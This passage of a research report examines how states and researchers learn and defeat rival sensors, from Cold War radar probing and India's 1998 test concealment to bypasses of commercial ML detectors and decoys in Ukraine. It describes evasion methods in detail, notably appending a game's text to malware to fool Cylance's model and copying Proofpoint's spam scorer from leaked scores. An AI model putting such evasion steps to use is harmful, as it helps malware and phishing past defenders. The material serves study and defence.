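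The pilot had reported seeing an aircraft that was not there, presumably because he expected one. A single reaction can therefore mislead even an attacker who hears every word. The reports of the spheres are better evidence, because the crews would have had to imagine several objects just as the balloons were rising.

Poteat says the team found that Soviet radars would detect the Oxcart as soon as it came over the horizon, but also learned how small an echo a later aircraft would need to avoid detection. By his account, the F-117 stealth fighter and the B-2 bomber eventually met the goals the engineers had set. He gives no figures, and he ran the project himself, but the main finding is easier to believe because it disappointed the programme that had asked for it.

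American analysts used another experiment to find out whether the Soviet Tall King radar could measure an aircraft's altitude as well as its distance and direction. An American reconnaissance plane over the Sea of Japan suddenly dropped 5,000 feet and climbed back, and a nearby NSA site confirmed that the Soviets had reported the change. This shows only that the air defences as a whole could measure altitude, since another radar might have supplied the figure.

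Hen House, a large radar that tracked American satellites, shows how outside information can make such tests misleading. When a satellite launch in California was delayed, the radar switched off, and it came back on the instant the rocket lifted off. Poteat attributes this to Soviet spies tipping off the radar's crew. Someone who saw only the radar's reaction might have thought it could detect launches in California by itself.

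PALLADIUM's results may not hold for an ordinary night, because the crews in Cuba were expecting an attack and may have noticed smaller blips than usual. The tests also could not reveal any radar modes that the Soviets were saving for a war.

### India's nuclear tests and the satellite photograph

In late 1995 American analysts saw what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in India's Thar Desert. Emails published by Burr (2013) show them puzzling over cables that seemed to change shape between satellite pictures, perhaps only because the angle had changed. One email described the images as "clear as mud". In December the US ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed a satellite photograph of the site to an aide of Prime Minister Narasimha Rao and warned that a test would backfire. The New York Times reported the suspicions on 15 December, within a few days of that meeting, and Rao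 did not go ahead with a test.

In May 1998 a new Indian government surprised Washington with several nuclear tests. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, argues that India had learned from the photograph the "keys" that image analysts used, such as movements of vehicles and equipment. This time crews worked at night and returned heavy machines to their old parking places by dawn. They hid the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and vegetation. Visiting scientists wore army fatigues to look like maintenance troops from above.

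Clark relies largely on press reports, and officials closer to the events were more cautious. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official inquiry, said at a CIA (1998) press conference that India had avoided signs that it "may have learned were of value to us". He blamed both the ambassador's disclosure and press reports, and thought the United States "probably did suffer a little bit" from them. In *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, Best (1998) likewise says only that the protest may have given India some insight into American intelligence collection.

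India could also have thought of many of these measures without the photograph. AP reported that satellite orbits were easy to predict, so crews could stop suspicious work during each pass, and that India had chosen a season of frequent sandstorms. Anyone who expects to be photographed from above will probably cover a shaft. The photograph could still have shown India how much detail the satellites captured and which details worried the analysts.

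The concealment was also incomplete. According to AP, the first clear signs of an imminent test emerged late the night before, when none of the image analysts responsible for India were on alert. Burr writes that satellite pictures could have given early warning but that nobody analysed them in time. Jeremiah said that only one analyst regularly worked on the problem and that much imagery went unseen. Ten analysts later spent five days on the material and pieced together some signs. Even then they struggled to say what was unusual, because similar activity had gone on at the site for most of the decade.

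Asked how far the surprise was an American failure and how far an Indian success, he answered "about equal". An invented example shows why the two are hard to separate. Suppose that satellites take ten pictures of the site before a test, that careless preparations show up in 80% of them and concealed ones in 20%, and that analysts examine each picture in time with a probability of either 100% or 20%. If every picture is independent of the others, the chance of a warning is:

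| | Every picture examined | One in five examined |
|---|---|---|
| Careless preparations | Almost 100% | 83% |
| Concealed preparations | 89% | 34% |

In this example neither concealment nor neglect does much damage alone, but together they cut the chance of a warning to about a third.

India also tried to shape what the analysts expected. AP reported that a State Department spokesman, James Rubin, had cited 20 recent high-level contacts in which Indian officials said they had no immediate plans to test. At the CIA press conference, Jeremiah said American officials had assumed India would not sacrifice its economic interests, although the governing party's manifesto had called for nuclear weapons. Under the decision rule in the first section, an analyst who thinks an event is very unlikely needs stronger evidence before raising an alert. India could therefore raise the threshold by reassuring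 the Americans, without changing anything at the site.

It was harder for India to confirm that the concealment was working, because it could not see what the analysts had concluded in 1998. But it knew that the Americans had protested when they saw preparations in 1995, so the absence of a similar protest was some evidence of success. It was better evidence than silence usually is, because Washington wanted to stop the test and so had a strong reason to speak up. India still couldn't know whether the analysts were using signs that it had not learned about from the photograph.

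### RYaN: a threshold without the weights

In 1981 Soviet intelligence services went on alert for a surprise American nuclear attack. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes their warning programme, RYaN, which ran until 1989 and involved close cooperation between the KGB and East Germany's Stasi. The programme included a computer model and lists of signs for intelligence officers to watch for. One list, the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), covered areas such as politics, the armed forces and the activities of Western intelligence services. An introduction to the documents republished by Strategic Study India (2014) gives the number of indicators as 292. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, had already passed on earlier lists.

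The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) described the computer model in a secret 1990 review. The KGB began using it in 1979 to compare Soviet and American strength, based on 40,000 weighted pieces of data. The model reportedly fixed American strength at 100. The KGB's specialists thought the Soviet Union would be safe with a score of 60 and preferred 70, but by 1984 its score had fallen to 45. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

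A partly blacked-out passage also mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. However, the Board said the model apparently had no connection to military operational plans, and the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model's results.

The United States had therefore learned a decision threshold, which outsiders rarely do. If the score was a simple ratio, a 12.5% rise in American strength with no change on the Soviet side would have lowered it from 45 to 40. But the United States didn't know the 40,000 items or their weights. No outsider could tell how much a new missile or a good year for the economy counted, or which American actions would bring the score down to 40. A list of indicators, by contrast, shows what officers were looking for but not how many signs it would take for Moscow to act.

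American analysts also disagreed for years about whether Soviet leaders really feared an attack. According to PFIAB, estimates in 1984 played down the war scare, and one in 1987 judged that the top leaders as a whole did not see a surprise attack in peacetime as a serious prospect. A 1988 estimate accepted the reports about RYaN, but few people were allowed to read it. A historical study by the CIA (1997) concluded that genuine fear was closer to the truth than disinformation. Unredacted (2014), however, reports that the Stasi's own notes contain hints of worries within the Stasi and the KGB about a lack of clear-headedness over RYaN.

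Comparing American military activity with Soviet reactions could have settled the matter, but many US officials told the Board that they could not match the two. The Board also found that evidence from double agents about changes in Soviet and allied spying had never reached the American list of key warning indicators.

Some of those double agents may have caused false alarms in the programme, which would have been an accidental decoy attack on a nuclear warning system. The FBI noted that they had been passing on material about American military plans that could be read as preparation for a first strike. During Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983, Soviet air forces raised their alert level. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence chief in Europe, recommended that US forces not respond in kind. PFIAB considered this a lucky decision, made without knowing how frightened the Soviets were.

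Stolen lists can also become outdated. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that the KGB had developed a new early-detection system by August 1984. Some of the indicators Gordievsky had passed to Britain may therefore have changed by the time the November list appeared.

### NORAD explains its speed filter

In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. Two days later General Glen VanHerck, head of the joint American and Canadian air defence command (NORAD), admitted that the command had failed to detect earlier balloons. According to Defense One (2023), he called this "a domain awareness gap" and said intelligence agencies had learned of those flights afterwards by other means.

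He gave more detail on 12 February, in a briefing published as the Department of Defense's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023). Radars use "velocity gates" to discard echoes from slow-moving objects, which would otherwise clutter the screen. NORAD had adjusted some of these gates to detect smaller objects, and it could also filter by altitude. By then American fighters had shot down three more objects, which the Pentagon had not yet identified.

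Lieutenant-General Alain Pelletier of NORAD later told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that NORAD's sensors had been set up to detect long-range aircraft and cruise missiles. After the balloon, he said, NORAD reanalysed its data and changed the filter to detect slower objects with smaller radar cross-sections. He thought this had probably made it possible to detect the later objects, but warned that it could also produce more false contacts from birds or windblown dust.

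A rival could learn from these statements that speed, altitude and size all affected what NORAD noticed, and that the earlier settings had let slow balloons through. China also learned that NORAD had been silent about the previous flights because it had missed them. Until then, China could not rule out that NORAD had been watching them quietly. The briefing also revealed that one part of the country lacked a data link for sharing ground-radar tracks with fighters, and that both the fighters and the radar operators had lost an object there.

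However, no official gave the value of any filter setting, and NORAD had already changed the setting that missed the balloons. Outsiders also can't tell how much the new setting helped, because VanHerck said that people were watching more carefully too, and the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) said only that better radar might partly explain the increase. A rival couldn't be sure how long the new setting would last. With it, NORAD could send fighters after birds or weather, which VanHerck said might have caused some earlier false alarms, and too many false alarms would put pressure on NORAD to tighten the filter again.

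### What each route can supply

The cases show several ways to learn about a rival's sensors, and each answers different questions:

| Route | What it supplied | How the learner could check it | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive measurement of Soviet radars | Power and coverage | Repeated flights | Receiver sensitivity and operators' skill |
| Probing in PALLADIUM | The smallest target that crews reported | Intercepted messages | Performance on an ordinary day or in war |
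| Disclosure to India | Some of the signs that analysts looked for | The absence of another protest | Other signs and other sensors |
| Disclosure by NORAD | The kind of filter and the direction of the change | Further flights | The filter's value |
| Human sources and other secret reporting on RYaN | Indicators and a reported threshold | Changes in Soviet spying | The weights and what leaders would do |

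Passive measurement works only on sensors that transmit, which excludes cameras. Probing was the only method that directly tested how small a target the Soviets could detect, and it worked because the NSA could listen to the crews. If software sends its alerts over an encrypted data link, there may be no crew conversation to intercept.

When a defender discloses information himself, his rival learns it easily, but the defender knows what he has given away. Clark argues that after 1995 American analysts should have been wary of relying so heavily on satellite images, and Jeremiah recommended looking for other kinds of indicators. If the rival learns from a human source instead, the defender may not know that anything has leaked. The source can reveal things that no outside experiment would show, such as the score that the KGB considered critical, but he can't easily repeat a measurement or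 say whether leaders would act on such a score.

The CIA did best when it combined different ways of gathering intelligence. For example, the engineers wanted to work out the size of Tall King's antenna from a military attaché's photographs, but the photographs showed nothing of known size. The antenna stood on a brick base, so, Poteat recalls, the engineers asked the CIA's spies to steal a brick from the local factory, without telling them what it was for.

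### Why a trained model is harder to pin down than a radar

A radar's power and sensitivity depend mostly on its hardware, which takes years to replace. The CIA measured Fan Song, the SA-2's radar, in 1963 and was still refining the results in 1967, according to Nance. The goals that PALLADIUM set were still useful to the designers of stealth aircraft that flew about two decades later. But a software update can change a trained model's decision boundary without any change visible from outside the building.

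NORAD's filter shows that the distinction between radar and machine learning is not clear-cut. Within about a week, NORAD had reanalysed its data and adjusted the software without changing the radars. An attacker who had measured only the hardware would have known what the radars could detect but misjudged what their operators would see.

Radar sensitivity is also simpler to describe than an image detector's. A crew that can detect a one-metre sphere can normally detect a two-metre sphere in the same place, so the team in Cuba could release spheres of different sizes and look for the smallest one reported. An image detector may recognise a small lorry but miss a larger one with an unusual load, so one successful probe is much less useful for predicting whether it will detect the next object.

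Retraining makes the attacker's task even harder. An attacker who has spent six months testing a certain kind of netting would have to start again once the defender found a few of the hidden vehicles and retrained the model on them.

Knowledge of the indicators may stay useful longer. An underground nuclear test needs a shaft, cables and heavy equipment, so what India learned in 1995 could still help in 1998 even if the analysts had changed how much weight they gave each sign. The same could be true of a model whose builders chose its indicators because the activity cannot happen without them. It is less likely with a neural network that has learned from pixels, since the network may rely on a shadow or the colour of disturbed soil, and retraining may replace that cue with another.

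## Field reports: commercial detectors and the war in Ukraine

In 2019 two small teams of security researchers each worked out how a commercial machine-learning detector judged its input, then found ways to mislead it. One detector looked for malware and the other for spam. Neither had much in common with a radar, but both were in daily use. The researchers had to learn how the detectors worked for themselves, while most of the laboratory attackers described so far received their knowledge from the experiment's designers.

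### An antivirus program that carried its own model

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from BlackBerry Cylance, uses a neural network to score program files from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers who claimed no expertise in AI learned to change that score.

The researchers' main advantage was having a copy of the model, which every customer receives because the product runs on the customer's own computer. Cylance had encrypted the model, but the researchers could call the product's scoring function from a small program they wrote. They could also read the scores in a detailed log once they switched it on. Both methods gave a score of −852 for a slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords. The researchers could then test as many files as they liked without alerting anyone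 when a file was flagged.

The code showed that the model used 7,000 features. Some described the structure of a file, such as its date stamp, and others depended on the text inside it. A separate list of exceptions could override the network if a file closely resembled one of a few dozen known families of programs.

The researchers first thought of disguising malware as a program on the list of exceptions. They dropped the idea because the comparison relied on thousands of features, some of them extremely hard to change. Text is much easier to change, since adding it needn't affect what a program does. But the model stored only scrambled fingerprints of the text it looked for, so they couldn't tell which words would help. One program on the list was a popular online game, and they guessed that Cylance had retrained the network to stop flagging it. If so, the network might have learned to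 treat the game's text as a sign that a program was harmless. They added that text to the password stealer, and its score rose from −852 to 999.

After some refinement, the same text got 340 of 384 malicious files (88.5%) past the detector, with an average score of 750. Scores were then so high that the exact threshold no longer mattered, which fits Biggio and colleagues' advice to push the score as far as possible. The researchers needed to find a group of features that was both influential and easy to change, and someone who saw only the detector's verdicts would have been unlikely to think of one particular game.

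MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, attributes the success to the list of exceptions overruling the network. By Skylight Cyber's own account, however, the list only supplied the hint, and the added text worked by changing the features that the main network scores.

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) disputed how widely the method worked, saying that it bypassed one component of the product in certain circumstances and was not universal. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a success rate of about 85% as reported and 50% in the company's internal tests. The two sides may have used different malware. CERT, which publishes warnings about software flaws, judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

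Skylight Cyber disclosed its method on 18 July 2019, and by 21 July the detector's maker was sending out a fix automatically. The fix added checks for tampering and for cases where a few features carried too much weight, and it removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT expected the fix to stop the published text from working but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for other tricks. It knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such tricks harder.

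In September, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it couldn't check the business edition. That month, BlackBerry Cylance announced in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) that the testing company SE Labs had tried the same technique and some others on the updated business product, whose machine learning had caught every sample. BlackBerry Cylance had asked for the test and didn't give the number of samples. The result is decent evidence that the fix worked against this bypass, but weaker evidence that it would work against the next one.

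The fix came within three days because the people who found the flaw published their work. A state that had made the same discovery would have kept it secret and might have used it for as long as the model stayed in service. Even after a fix, the state would have known most of the model's feature set.

### An email filter that sent out its scores

Proofpoint's Email Protection, which screens companies' incoming mail, wrote its spam scores into each message's header, a block of technical information that mail programs normally hide. Unlike Skylight Cyber, Pearce and Landers (2019) did not have the model they were studying, but in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* they published code for collecting its scores and building a copy from them.

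According to MITRE, the researchers sent many emails through the system and read the scores in the headers. They chose a score that ran from 1 to 999, with higher meaning safer, because it correlated with several others. They then trained a small neural network to predict it from the words in a message, ignoring their order. A score with 999 possible values can be about as informative as ten yes-or-no answers, so the leaked scores may have saved them many probes.

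They could now search the copy for influential words without sending any more mail. "Calculation" and "asset" were associated with good scores, and "software" and "unsub" with bad ones. They used these findings to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter.

MITRE's catalogue states that the emails bypassed the filter but gives no success rate. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, states only that an attacker could craft emails that receive better scores, with the goal of delivering them.

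In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint focused on why a better score would not necessarily get an email delivered. The copied score was an interim score that the product did not use directly to block spam. The great majority of customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its scoring to each recipient in real time. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy that took a day to build would already be somewhat out of date.

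The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but its objection points to a gap in what Pearce and Landers had learned. They knew which words moved one score, but not how the product combined that score with the other engines' results or at what point it blocked a message. A state that learned how one of a rival's sensors scores its targets would have the same gap if it didn't know how the rival combined those scores with results from other sensors.

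The leak was easy to close. Some of the scores could reach an outsider in bounce messages, which a mail system returns when an address doesn't exist. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail for unknown addresses before their systems sent a bounce containing the scores. Customers could also leave the scores out of the headers, which the company said had no effect on how well the product worked.

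### Attacks with less to go on

Researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky attacked one of their own detectors, whose model runs in the cloud. Software on the user's computer measures a file's features and sends them to the model, which returns a verdict. The researchers could take this software apart to learn which features it measured, but they could learn about the model only from its verdicts. They ran a collection of malicious and harmless files through the product, trained a surrogate model on the verdicts, and altered malware until the surrogate classified it as harmless. According to MITRE, most of the altered files also got past the real model.

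These attackers knew the features and could get as many verdicts as they wanted, but had no access to the weights. Their success fits Suciu and colleagues' results with hidden features, though Kaspersky's team did not compare them with an attacker who did not know the features.

Another team in the same catalogue had to attack through a camera. It used a valid account with a commercial face-identification service to find out which people the system could recognise, then trained a surrogate on public data. It calculated a pattern designed to keep working when the camera's view of it changed, printed the pattern and put it in place. The service then made the misidentifications the team wanted, although the team had never seen its model. MITRE's record includes no distances, lighting conditions or success rate, so the result is hard to compare with the Jeep trial.

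| Detector | What the researchers could use | What they learned | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance | The model, and its score for any file | Features, weights and exceptions | 88.5% of 384 files passed; 50% in the company's own tests |
| Proofpoint | An interim score for each email | Words that moved that score | Better scores, no success rate |
| Kaspersky | The measuring software, and verdicts | The feature set | Most altered files passed |
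| Face-identification service | An account that answered queries | Whom the system could recognise | Chosen misidentifications, no success rate |

### How criminals go about it

All four attacks came from researchers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues asked what criminals do. Many laboratory attacks depend on gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel or feature affects the model's error. According to Eykholt and colleagues, Apruzzese's team examined web pages that had reached a working phishing detector, which tries to recognise pages that imitate, say, a bank's login screen. The team found only small traces of attempts to mislead the model, and none used a published attack. The phishers had blurred pictures, cropped them or misspelled words.

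A phisher can do all this knowing only that some program compares his page with the real one. If one version fails, he can put up another for almost no money, and he soon finds out whether victims arrive.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has had some influence on research into intrusion detectors, which search network traffic for signs of a break-in. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point but cites the same group, so the finding has gained little independent support since 2023.

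This evidence also has limits. A defender can count only the attacks he notices, and someone who perfected his attack on a surrogate and succeeded on the first attempt may leave no trace. Criminals can also move on to an easier victim, while a state that wants to hide a launcher from one particular rival cannot, and it can afford specialists.

MITRE records two frauds in which the criminals did not need the model's settings. Attackers who wanted to issue false invoices through a tax system bought people's face photographs, turned them into videos with blinking eyes, and fed the videos to the face-recognition service in place of the camera's picture. Eykholt and colleagues, who place the fraud in China in 2018, describe it as closer to brute force than to a designed attack. In California, a man used stolen identities to get fake driving licences that showed him in various wigs. He understood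 that the software of ID.me, an identity-checking company, would compare the licence photograph with a selfie, and he uploaded both to claim unemployment benefit. The software correctly matched the two pictures, since both showed him, and some claims went forward.

### Why a military sensor gives less away

A state can't buy a copy of its rival's warning system and read the log, and it can't get scores back from a satellite. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed four cases from MITRE's catalogue, including those involving Proofpoint and Kaspersky, and found that in three of them the service let outsiders query the model freely by design. In the fourth, a company had left its code and passwords exposed on a badly configured server. None of the four defenders seems to have made much effort to stop the probing.

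Intrusion detectors are closer to the military case. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* points out that a real attacker cannot access the deployed model's gradients and that nobody designs these detectors for outsiders to query. Their features also depend on one another, like an air force's flights and transmissions, so the attacker cannot set each one independently. The paper argues that the most practical attacks are blind alterations that require no knowledge of the model and no queries. "Practical" here means that anyone can carry them out, not that they usually succeed.

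Military secrecy protects a model better than it protects information about the model, because armed forces publish tenders, their officers write articles, and their suppliers advertise. Attacks on commercial systems have started from similar public sources. Skylight Cyber began with Cylance's patents and public talks, and researchers who attacked online translation services used published papers to identify the services' training data and model architectures before sending any queries.

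An intruder or a spy could make this inference unnecessary by stealing the model. In one of MITRE's cases, a team logged into the target's network with a valid account, found the model file and the training data, and copied both. It designed its attack at leisure and used the production system only to confirm that the attack worked. A state would probably have to attack without testing on the rival's live system first.

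Evidence that any state has done this to a rival's military sensor is harder to find. A former official who led digital transformation at the CIA writes in The Cipher Brief that attacks on AI "are not theoretical", but the article's military examples are hypothetical, such as a reconnaissance drone that mistakes vehicles with a special pattern for civilian infrastructure. The article documents no case in which a state learned how such a model worked and then fooled it.

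### The radio call at Pokrovsk

A recent account from Ukraine describes a probe and the reaction to it. On the night of 5 January 2025, Édouard Maurin was in a command post at Pokrovsk. Ukrainian troops were due to move into a trench at nearby Kotlyne the next day, but the command post didn't know whether the Russians had already taken it. Knowing that the Russians were listening to the radio, Maurin radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. About two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker with a third, unarmed person, apparently a prisoner, and starting to check the trench.

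According to Maurin in War on the Rocks (October 2026), the reaction showed that the Russians held the position, were listening, and would act on what they heard. The soldiers might have come out by chance, but if patrols appeared at random about once an hour, the probability of seeing one within any given two minutes would be only about 3%.

As in PALLADIUM, a separate channel, in this case a drone already overhead, showed the effect of the false signal. The trick also worked again later, when Maurin's side pretended to hold other ground while it evacuated survivors elsewhere.

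Maurin wants armies to aim such deceptions at the whole automated chain that detects, classifies and combines signals, as well as at enemy commanders. The call at Kotlyne drew a human reaction, but he describes its effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". He adds that not every targeting chain is automated. His caution is more credible because he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys and would profit from a bolder claim.

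Maurin could hardly have done better from his position. If a program had picked his call out of the intercepted traffic and passed it to an officer, the drone would have recorded the same two soldiers walking out of the same bunker. Maurin would have learned nothing about the program's indicators or its threshold.

### Decoy drones and the price of an interceptor

Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed decoy drones, including the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, into its attacks on Ukraine. They carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that reflects radar waves back towards their source, so a small, cheap drone returns an echo much like an armed Shahed's. Maurin cites media reports that decoys have made up half of the drones in these attacks.

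Russia needs little reconnaissance to build such a decoy because it can measure its own Shaheds. If a Ukrainian detector relies on the radar echo and is good at catching real Shaheds, it will also react to a close copy, whatever its threshold. Russia would gain more from knowing whether the detector also uses something the lens doesn't imitate, such as the sound of the engine. The decoy's builders therefore need to know the detector's feature set, but not its weights or threshold.

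Even if Ukraine fires at a decoy, that doesn't show that it fooled a model. Ukrainian commanders may suspect that a drone is harmless and still decide to shoot it down. On a simple reckoning, with an interceptor that never misses, firing pays when

(chance that the drone is armed) × (damage if it gets through) > (cost of the interceptor)

Suppose an armed drone would do $2 million of damage and a missile costs $500,000. Firing is then worthwhile when the chance that the drone is armed exceeds 25%. If half the swarm is armed and the defender can't tell armed drones from decoys, he should fire at all of them. Each missile he fires at a decoy costs more than 50 times as much as the decoy, which Maurin prices below $10,000. A good classifier would save the defender a lot of money by letting him ignore the decoys.

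Ukraine also has the Sting, an interceptor drone that costs about $2,500, which lowers the break-even chance to about one in 800. Each Sting costs perhaps a quarter of a decoy's price, so the defender can shoot at practically everything. Fooling a classifier with decoys then becomes much less valuable, even if the classifier hasn't changed. Maurin thinks Ukraine developed cheaper interceptors because of the imbalance in cost.

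Maurin expects a new decoy to work best when the other side first meets it. A system trained on confirmed examples should recognise that type, but until then the decoy may create a false picture or at least use up analysts' attention and computing capacity. He guesses that this period is short but doesn't know its length, and he presents both effects as hypotheses because outsiders can't observe the classifiers' outputs. The reports from Ukraine establish that Russia flies decoys in large numbers and that decoys can drain stocks of expensive interceptors, but not how often a machine-learning model has mistaken a decoy for a Shahed.

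Ground decoys are less cost-effective. By Maurin's figures, a high-end inflatable vehicle costs $10,000 to $100,000. That is worth spending to draw a Javelin missile, for which the Pentagon paid $216,717 in 2021, but a mass-produced attack drone costs only about $400 without its special sensor and explosives. A $10,000 dummy would have to absorb 25 such drones to recover its cost. Small radio emitters that imitate a vehicle could be cheap enough, but he knows of no documented use of disposable emitters at such a low price.

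A dummy can still be worth its price if it helps troops move. In September 2026 Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook Nove in an operation called Vivaldi, and its commander, Andriy Biletsky, called deception a key factor. The corps says a special unit used fake signatures to give the Russians a false picture of the battlefield. But the operation also struck Russian drone teams and electronic-warfare equipment, and by the corps's count it disrupted or suppressed around 20,000 drones. Outsiders cannot tell how much the fake signatures contributed, or whether they misled software, people or both.

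### Tyres on bombers

In 2023 satellite pictures showed car tyres on the wings and bodies of Russian bombers. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered another explanation, saying that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft.

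This is plausible because a weapon that compares its camera's view with stored pictures of a bomber depends on outlines and contrasts, and rows of dark circles break up both. If bombers resemble the cars in Shrestha and colleagues' tests, where almost any object on the roof fooled the detector, an air force wouldn't need to calculate what to put on them.

Moore's explanation covers how tyres affect such models in general. It doesn't document a Ukrainian weapon missing its target or establish whether Russia had studied one. A crew could have thought of using tyres knowing only that something with a camera might be coming. The crew would also have had trouble judging whether the tyres worked, since a bomber that survived the night may have fooled a missile or may never have been fired at.

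### Models that fall from the sky

An enemy who recovers a weapon may also recover the recognition software it carries. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, contained a Jetson Orin, a small commercial Nvidia computer that can run image-recognition networks on board. Ukrainian engineers can estimate from the computer how large a network the drone could run and how fast, and can learn from the camera what detail the network receives. Both would help them build a surrogate model. But finding the hardware does not mean they recovered the trained weights, which the crash may have destroyed or the builders may have encrypted.

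The commercial cases suggest that encryption alone might not protect a model. Skylight Cyber got scores out of Cylance's model while it was still encrypted, because the product contained everything required to run it. Researchers in another of MITRE's cases searched Google's app store for phone apps with built-in neural networks and extracted the models from them. If a captured drone still worked, its captors, like Skylight, might not need to read the weights. They could probe the drone as a private copy of the target without its builders finding out.

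But a drone is harder to study than a phone app. It may arrive in pieces, its designers expect to lose it, and the next batch may carry different software. Above all, it contains only the model it uses in flight. A model that reviews satellite pictures or looks for preparations for war can stay in a guarded building, so this route is more promising for sensors on weapons than for strategic warning.

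### Decoy phones with invented habits

The US Department of Defense is looking for a way to deceive a rival's models through mobile phones. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones*, reports on a solicitation in the department's research programme for small businesses, open from 23 September to 21 October 2026. According to the solicitation, adversaries can use the data that phones constantly give off, such as location and identification numbers, to follow people's daily routines and notice deviations that may point to a special event. The department wants AI-generated personalities that behave like real people, so that an enemy's AI has trouble finding the patterns in real phone traffic.

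Suppose 200 phones are normally in the town beside a base on weekday evenings, and one evening only 40 are. A model trained on the usual pattern can flag the drop without information about its cause. If 160 decoy phones reproduced the usual shopping trips and late messages, the drop would disappear.

Hiding this way, like Biggio and colleagues' imitation of harmless examples, mostly requires knowing what ordinary behaviour looks like, and the Pentagon can learn this by recording its own people. But it would still have to find out which traces the rival collects, because someone who watched the car park as well as the phone network would see that the drivers had gone.

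Identifying one decoy phone could also help a rival find the others. If one program invents all the personalities, they may share small habits that real people lack, and the rival could train his model to look for those habits.

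## Tests of measures that keep the detector's settings uncertain

Armed forces that rely on a sensing model can make its settings harder for a rival to learn, or make what the rival learns go out of date sooner. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, and most of them reduce accuracy, increase false alarms or require more work.

### Designs and keys

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in Paris, argued that a military cipher should stay secure even after the enemy has captured the whole system. Its users should need to protect only a key, which they can change whenever they like. Many people have to know the design, so it eventually leaks, and replacing it takes years. Security engineers now apply the same principle to many systems besides ciphers.

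A sensing model has nothing that works quite like a cryptographic key. In RAND's tests, an attacker who trained his own copy using the same data and architecture did almost as much damage as one who had the model's weights. Retraining the same network on the same data would therefore be a poor substitute for changing a key.

Secrecy can still be useful if it makes an attack harder. Zhang and colleagues at RAND expect that an enemy who hears of an image-recognition system would correctly guess that it uses a convolutional network, but would still have to work out many other design choices. This protection may not last against an attacker who can query the model. Vorobeychik and Li prove in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if the builders can learn a classifier efficiently, an attacker can also reverse-engineer it efficiently. Hiding the classifier's settings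 then only delays the attacker, unless the defender also cuts off his feedback.

### What one disclosed fact costs

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much a defender loses by disclosing whether it has hardened its model against manipulated pictures. They tried nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, using 18 as surrogates and the rest as targets. The attacker never queried the target, so he had to guess whether to build his attack on an ordinary surrogate or a hardened one.

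Usually he did best by matching the target. For one of the nine attacks, these are the target's error rates on ImageNet:

| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who announces a hardened model will face an attacker using a hardened surrogate, and the model's error rate will be 36.41%. If the defender instead secretly switches to an ordinary model 21.5% of the time, the error rate is 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker picks, which is 0.34 percentage points lower.

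Across nine attacks and two sets of photographs, disclosure made the defender worse off in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure made the defender 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and no worse off on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues consider these losses notable because the attacker learned so little, and an attacker who knew which defence the model used might gain more.

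Hardening the models prevented far more errors than keeping the hardening secret did. On CIFAR-10, the average attack from an ordinary surrogate caused 77% errors on ordinary targets and 15% on hardened ones. An attacker who knew about the hardening and switched to a typical hardened surrogate raised the error rate on hardened targets to only 21%. The hardened models classified 88% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 94% for the ordinary models.

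How much openness harms the defender also depends on what he discloses. In this game, an open defender has to pick one kind of model and say which. He could instead publish the odds, 21.5% ordinary and 78.5% hardened, and hide only which model is running today. By the minimax theorem, publishing the odds does not put him at a disadvantage in a game where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The odds then correspond to the public design in Kerckhoffs's principle, and the day's choice of model corresponds to the secret key.

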